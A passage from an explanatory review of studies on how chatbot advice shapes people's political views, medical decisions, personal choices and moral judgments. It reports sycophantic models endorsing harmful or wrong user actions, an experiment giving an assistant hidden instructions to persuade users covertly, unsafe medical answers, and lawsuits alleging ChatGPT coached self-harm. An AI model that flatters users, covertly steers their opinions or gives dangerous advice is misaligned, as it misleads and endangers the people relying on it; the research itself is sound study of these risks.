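Tests of released models usually find a lean to the left as well. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly to the right, but its score was not significantly different from zero.

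Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters. They found that the models looked moderate on average because they took strongly partisan positions on opposite sides of different topics, which cancelled out.

Slant also depends on the task. Before Sweden's 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues asked six models to write texts such as essays and blog posts about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). All six were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, and Grok differed most on topics such as migration, crime and gender.

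### Answers that follow the user's wording

Tests of default slant aim for neutral wording, but users often choose words that reveal their own politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten disputed topics, with the wording slanted in opposite directions. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The slanted wording moved the models' answers toward the side associated with it, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

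Questions that assumed opposing claims, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow, produced a larger gap of 1.14 points. Part of that gap may arise because the model is responding to different claims.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this tendency ideological mimicry. Changing only the terms made the seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, switch sides in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

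Models also adapted their answers to users' stated politics. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points across models, but the user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. The gender differences that Kearney and colleagues found may have come from opinions in the users' earlier messages.

Mimicry could come from pretraining or from later training on human ratings. In the pretraining text, writers who use the term "illegal immigrants" probably argue more often for strict policies, so a model that learns to continue such text will too. Human raters may then reward answers that agree with them. The study did not compare training stages, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

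A slant that follows the user would tend to confirm existing opinions, whereas Fisher and colleagues' partisan models drew people toward the other party's position. A slant that follows the user may also be harder to notice, because the answer sounds like common sense to the person who asked. No users took part in the study of this kind of slant, so it doesn't show whether such answers make people's views more extreme.

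### Default slant and ordinary use

Some experiments have tested whether a model's own slant changes opinions. When Aldahoul and Ibrahim randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model, the voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), models not designed to persuade leaned toward Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and Trump supporters tended to support him less after talking to the models.

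In both studies, the researchers arranged for people to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 people to use it regularly. For some users, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an unmodified assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

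Eight weeks of using an assistant with a hidden slant moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Four in ten people with the slanted assistant never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy.

Rarity explains only part of the difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people is:

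Effect on people who received the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation that contained them, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, users of the slanted assistant rated it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

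A default slant has more chances to influence people than this hidden one did, because it can affect answers on any issue, including those users raise themselves. But people don't raise politics often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

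## Medical decisions made with a chatbot's help

People often ask chatbots about their health. By OpenAI's own count, more than 230 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week (cited in eClinicalMedicine, *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, 2026). Independent figures are older. A 2024 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, found that one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month (cited in Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

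Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether medical advice from chatbots helps people. They didn't plant errors or tell the chatbots to argue for a position, so the mistakes came from the chatbots themselves. The trial covers the steps from a chatbot's answer to a user's decision. However, it counts mistakes of every kind without showing which came from bias in the training data.

### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

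Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that people might face at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering for each one. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, because real patients also have to work out which details matter.

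The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action for up to two scenarios and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

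The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used them chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

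### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the right answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Out of 100 scenarios, a model would name a relevant condition in about 95 when working alone and in about 69 when talking with a user, but fewer than 35 users would include one in their final answer. So at least half of the conversations in which the model suggested a relevant condition led to a final answer without one.

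Incomplete descriptions caused part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

Doctors ask questions before giving advice because they expect patients to leave things out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. Chatbots often don't ask these questions. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested 11 models on cases that revealed a patient's symptoms gradually. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt meant to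 help them.

The models also made mistakes with the information they had. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, although the place had little to do with the illness. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two conversations the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more details.

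Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Someone with a real haemorrhage who followed the first answer could die. A single pair of messages can't show whether the wording caused the different advice or the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That is less than five percentage points better than they would have done, on average, by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

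### Too little reliance as well as too much

These results show people relying on the chatbot both too much and too little. Some accepted wrong suggestions, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But people who read the name of the right condition and left it out of their answer relied on the chatbot too little. Another participant appears to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it.

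A general warning to trust chatbots less would therefore solve one problem and worsen the other. Yazan and colleagues found the same trade-off in their trivia experiment. People who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong.

People may reject good advice partly because it sounds odd. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults accurate advice that either matched common expectations or went against them. For example, a patient with chest discomfort might unexpectedly hear that the details made a heart attack unlikely and that treating acid reflux was enough. People found the unexpected advice less credible, especially when the stakes were high. Bean and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

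Following the chatbot completely would not have been enough either. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, which is better than the participants' 43% overall but would still leave many people in the wrong place for treatment.

Tests without human users missed most of this. On questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on particular scenarios did not predict real people's scores. Audits of how medical advice varies by patient group usually have no human users either, so they may be a poor guide to what patients would do.

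The trial has limits. Participants imagined being ill, which is less frightening than actual chest pain but also gives people less reason to try hard. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but are unsure whether people using them will do better too.

### Newer models, and trials that show a benefit

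Newer models do well on many medical questions when tested alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers to 150 questions about breathing and lung problems were clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. All three did worse on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones, and worst on acute symptoms and emergencies.

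Chatbots seem to be improving more slowly at judging how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, has a similar weakness. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the tool underestimated about half of emergencies, though it recognised textbook ones such as stroke. When a borderline case mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the odds that the tool changed its recommendation were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were toward less urgent care. Some of the tool's failures may come from the test itself, since *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*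 (2026) argues that the way a test poses its questions affects how often models fail.

Several studies have put AI in front of people with better results:

- **Medical students:** In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right, and none of the others did.
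- **Patients with symptoms:** Cotte and colleagues found that a platform for assessing symptoms made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of health care, as Xi (2026) reports in a summary for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine.
- **Patients before an appointment:** A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

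The students' success fits the idea that much of the difficulty lies in the conversation. Medical students know which findings to mention and can judge a list of possible diagnoses, and Bean and colleagues' participants did both badly. A chatbot that takes a history might solve the first problem for untrained patients by asking about symptoms they would have left out.

Better advice may not improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial in Kenya in which health workers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant. Treatment rarely failed even without the AI, so there was little room for improvement.

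None of these trials compared members of the public using a 2026 chatbot with others using a search engine. The website Syfrah lists a randomised trial that comes close. It assigns people to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares how well they diagnose common illnesses and decide what care to seek.

In a field experiment at a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province, patients could use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) suggests that the chatbot's advice might not be neutral, because developers train models to be cautious about medication. Patients might then arrive wanting tests instead of medicines. If so, a safety measure from post-training would have introduced a bias, and the doctor might go along with the patient's preference without knowing where it came from.

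### Inaccurate answers that looked as good as a doctor's

Bean and colleagues' participants had to get advice from a chatbot before judging it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested only how people judge advice, in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had a language model answer them. Four doctors judged 56% of the AI answers to be highly accurate. The researchers then compiled three sets of 30 answers: doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers.

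In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50 to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second experiment, people rated the answers without knowing the source. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also said they would be likely to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

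The doctors' answers were a fairly low standard for comparison. The examples in the paper read like hurried forum posts, with spelling mistakes and abrupt openings. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor began with "No" and explained why in dense medical language. The AI wrote that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee. A reader without medical training could easily prefer the AI's answer.

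The "low accuracy" group also included some answers that were doubtful rather than wrong, such as any that three doctors graded "maybe" and one graded "yes". Participants still trusted low-accuracy answers about as much as answers that doctors had written. Denecke and Gabarron's participants, however, seldom accepted inaccurate advice, perhaps because the questions covered familiar complaints such as heartburn.

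People in the unlabelled experiment didn't know which answers came from AI, so they preferred the AI answers because of how they read. When Landrum and colleagues named the source, people rated advice from a nurse as more credible than the same advice from ChatGPT or an "AI nurse". Shekar and colleagues likewise found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them.

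People may say they would follow advice and then not follow it. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to measuring behaviour in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They had 385 UK adults decide what care an imaginary patient needed, read advice from OpenAI's o3 model and decide again. Switching was more closely linked to trust in that advice than to trust in technology generally. In both studies, though, the patient was someone other than the participant.

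### A man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a patient who acted on a chatbot's advice. A 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him in hospital against his will. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which doctors often saw in the early 20th century, when many medicines contained bromide. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

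The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. He could find advice only about cutting down on sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked, whether he mentioned eating the substance or whether ChatGPT warned him against it. From the dates, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The man said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors add that this was probably for another purpose, such as cleaning.

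They did ask ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Later descriptions are often more definite. For instance, Kopka and colleagues write that he followed advice on reducing his salt intake, which the case report doesn't establish.

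The case is also poor evidence of bias inherited from training data. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so the answer may have been true but still dangerous to someone planning a meal. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* describes research at Duke University on 11,000 real health conversations, which similarly found answers that were technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lacked context. Many users asked leading questions, such as what dose of a drug to take when the drug might be the wrong choice. One user asked how to perform a medical procedure at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions.

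Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome*. The company pointed to its terms, which tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source.

### Clinic websites in answers about stem cells

Web pages that a chatbot reads after the user asks a question can also slant its health advice. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web and base the answer partly on what they find. Those pages may not be in the training data, and may even have been published after training ended.

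To examine such sources, researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem-cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Clinics sell these treatments for all three conditions, often with claims that the evidence doesn't support. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, and 23.4% of these led to businesses selling treatments, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). An average answer had about nine links, about two of them to sellers. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, and government and other public bodies for 3.7%.

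The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Share of links that led to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Developers train all these models on large amounts of web text, so differences this big probably come more from how each chatbot searches and which pages it cites. Search also seems to explain why 17.3% of the links to businesses led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that doesn't involve stem cells and that the researchers hadn't asked about. The researchers believe these clinics had published pages about stem cells just to appear in more searches.

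The researchers counted links, and a link to a clinic doesn't prove that the answer repeated the clinic's claims. A chatbot could cite a seller's page while warning against the treatment. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, still worries that a respectable-looking link makes an answer look like established fact. A parent who sees the link may not notice that the source is selling something.

Training data could also slant the answers, because the web text that developers collect includes clinics' pages. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help separate the effect of training data from that of retrieval. If the enthusiasm for stem cells disappeared, retrieval would be the more likely cause.

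The remedy for biased advice depends on whether the bias came from search results or from training. A developer can block a clinic's website from search results in an afternoon, but removing what a model learned from similar pages may take new training. Apple has chosen to restrict the sources in a study app it launched in November 2026, which the company says will answer health questions using only trusted medical research, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). Good sources would not have helped every participant in Bean and colleagues' trial, however. Command R+ searched the web before answering, and the people who used it still did no better than the control group.

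## Personal and moral advice that people act on

The people in Bean and colleagues' medical trial only imagined being ill, so their choices had no consequences for them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people ask a chatbot about real personal problems, then checked two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They didn't add bias or errors to the advice, so the trial measures how often people act on a chatbot's ordinary advice and how they feel afterwards.

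### Acting on advice from GPT-4o

In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, each with a different combination of instructions for the model. The instructions either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, asked for concrete steps or general advice, and included or left out personal information such as the user's questionnaire answers and details of the problem. The ninth group, the control, chatted about a hobby or interest.

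About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for concrete steps made a reliable difference.

The researchers found no clear link between the stakes of the advice and whether people followed it. They measured stakes by having a language model rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was. Even among people with very severe problems, 62% followed the advice. These comparisons weren't randomised, though, and most of the problems were fairly minor.

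The 75.6% counts people who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, not people whose behaviour it changed. Some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who already planned to see a doctor would also count as following advice to see one. In the control group, 59.5% said they had taken up GPT-4o's suggestions about hobbies, which suggests that much of the 75.6% has little to do with personal problems. The trial had no group that thought about a problem without a chatbot, so it can't show how many would have done the same things anyway.

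The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back where they started. People who followed advice reported greater improvements than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

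Findings from a single conversation may also not apply to regular use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Changes in how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

### Following advice without being harmed

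A high rate of following advice is good if the advice is sound. To protect participants, Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every message from GPT-4o and replace any that looked harmful. About 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful, and without this check, 22 people (0.96% of the sample) would have seen at least one. If 75.6% of those people had followed the harmful advice, that would have been about 17 of the 2,302 participants.

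That calculation is rough, partly because people might recognise harmful advice and ignore it. The definition of harm is also uncertain. The researchers trained the checking model on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, whose agreement with one another was only slight to fair. They dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, which made the remaining ratings more reliable but left out the cases experts find hardest.

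Checking messages one at a time would also miss most of the bias in the salary advice that Born and colleagues studied, because it appears only when someone compares answers to different users.

The researchers also looked for people whose mental health got worse. In every group, including the control, about 6 to 8% moved into the clinical range on a short test of depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms. The trial found no sign that a single filtered conversation about a problem does more harm than one about a hobby, but it did not test long conversations with people in crisis.

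### Chatbots that take the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually give only their own side. A good adviser allows for this, but a sycophantic chatbot may not. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

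In one of the cases, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers used three collections of requests:

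- **General advice:** People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The models' rate was 48% higher. The paper's chart marks each model's distance from the human rate, which suggests that these are percentage points and that the models endorsed about 87%.
- **Users in the wrong:** In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, the community had decided that the writer was at fault. The models cleared the writer in 51% of them.
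- **Harmful conduct:** The models endorsed 47% of actions that involved harm, deceit or illegality, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers were in the wrong. A model that answered at random would have judged half of those writers not to be in the wrong. The third result leaves out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The typical model took a clear position on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the action in roughly one in ten of all the statements. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the unclear answers in other ways.

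### Effects on apologies and trust

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared advice that took the user's side with advice that told the user they were wrong. Two experiments asked people to imagine a dilemma and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic advice compared with the critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale:

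| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

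People rated advice that took their side as higher in quality, trusted its source more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. Agreement also affected whether people thought they were right and wanted to make amends, but a friendlier tone made no significant difference to either. By contrast, Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made false health claims more credible.

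The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to the study's preprint (2025), the researchers instructed the live-chat model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. No group received neutral advice, so part of the gap may come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. The researchers also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, according to the preprint. Some participants may therefore have been in the right, in which case an apology would not have been the better outcome. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem because other people had already judged the user to be at fault.

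Luettgau and colleagues found no link between GPT-4o's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. In an exploratory analysis, however, people were more likely to follow its advice when it flattered them or tried to win their approval. Sycophancy may affect what people do more than whether they act, since someone told they were right has little reason to apologise.

### The source of the agreement

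The usual explanation for sycophancy is post-training on human ratings, which rewards agreement if raters prefer it. Cheng and colleagues found this preference in their participants, who rated sycophantic advice as better.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on human ratings increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose a model takes the user's side in 40% of its answers before this training, but in 75% of those that would score highest. Training that favours high-scoring answers then raises the overall share above 40%. The ratings amplify a tendency the model already has, but this doesn't explain where that tendency came from.

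Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three open models. One of their tests used the same kinds of personal questions as Cheng and colleagues. It scored how often a model validated users' feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise:

| Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Finished |
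|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Almost all of the increase came from training on the example answers, before the models were trained on preference data. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues estimated that the example answers were about as sycophantic on average as the preference data, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers.

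Human ratings may still have contributed indirectly, because many of the example answers came from other companies' chatbots, which had already learned from human preferences. The test also counts sympathy as sycophancy, though comforting an upset person is often right, so some of the increase in the table may be politeness.

Pretraining text seems to contribute a different part of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer. Every pretrained model already shifted toward the claim, and shifted more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. A model would learn this from human writing, since people usually defer to professors too. Giving up a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained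 models but appeared in every post-trained one.

People prefer agreeable answers less consistently than the usual explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the difference was often largest where the user was right. The results varied between datasets when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the cases closest to a one-sided account of a quarrel. In these cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in a five-country project slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

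Developers therefore have some control over sycophancy through their choice of raters and example answers. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question also increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, personal information made people more likely to follow the advice. A chatbot that remembers its users could thus give them more agreeable advice that they are also more likely to follow, though no experiment here tested both effects together.

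### Moral advice from a philosopher or a chatbot

A chatbot's influence can't all come from agreeing with people, since they also change their moral judgments when it argues against them. In an early test in 2023, Krügel and colleagues showed people prewritten chatbot advice about the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. People's judgments moved toward the advice. But few people ever face such a choice, and the participants couldn't talk to the chatbot.

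In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote one piece of advice for keeping the promise and another for selling online. In the first of three studies, 189 people each read the advice for one side. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields.

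People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read the generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous, but whether the advice was labelled as the philosopher's or ChatGPT's made no significant difference to their judgments. The study was too small to rule out a difference of about 10 points between the two advisers' influence. Larger and repeated tests make it more believable that human and AI advisers have equal influence. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern among 801 people who read identical advice about a conflict under a human or an AI label. Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advice in four studies.

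In Landes and colleagues' second study, 490 people first judged a dilemma and then asked a real chatbot for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. It told one person who asked about lazy teammates on a group project to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated this chatbot far lower than the useful one. But when both chatbots then showed the same prewritten advice about the original dilemma, people moved toward it by similar amounts. The average change was 18.5 points, which is probably larger than usual because the researchers used only dilemmas on which the advice had worked in the first study. The similar effect of the two chatbots resembles Jones and colleagues' finding that, without feedback, students were no more wary of an adviser that had always been wrong.

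In the third study, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept each answer if it seems good enough, instead of weighing its arguments or the adviser's record. Alternatively, the chatbot's reasons may add little because people can easily think of their own reasons for keeping a promise to an uncle.

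Low trust in a chatbot therefore gives people little protection from its moral biases, such as the preference for inaction that Dolan describes. Advice about investing also influences people who have little trust in it.

### Lawsuits over harmful advice

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan violence and coached people to kill themselves. The suits rest on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

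OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will add more safeguards, though no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The experiments support parts of the states' argument. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust agreeable advice more, and Luettgau and colleagues found that most people say they follow a chatbot's advice. Neither study shows that ChatGPT caused any of the alleged injuries. A court would have to examine what the chatbot wrote in each case and what the person would have done without its advice.

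The lack of lasting harm in Luettgau and colleagues' trial is also weak evidence against the suits. Participants had one short, filtered conversation, while some of the alleged harms involve vulnerable people and long use. The trial was also too small to detect rare injuries. A harm that affected one user in 10,000 would probably not have appeared among 2,302 people, but it would affect 100 in every million users.

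## Distrust, disclosure and disclaimers as protection

Companies often respond to the risk of bad chatbot advice by telling users about it, such as by warning that the chatbot may make mistakes or disclosing that they earn money from a recommendation. Both measures depend on the assumption that people who know about a risk will judge advice more carefully. In most experiments that test this assumption, the researchers planted or selected the bad advice, so the results show how well a protection works but not how often people need it.

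### Two funds that track the same index

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gave people an investment choice with a right answer. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors and the rest played banks or financial advisers. Each investor had 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund each time. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index. One took a commission of 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final sum, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

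Both funds grow at the same rate, so the better one is whichever has the larger value of:

Payment after fees = (payment − commission) × (1 − final fee)

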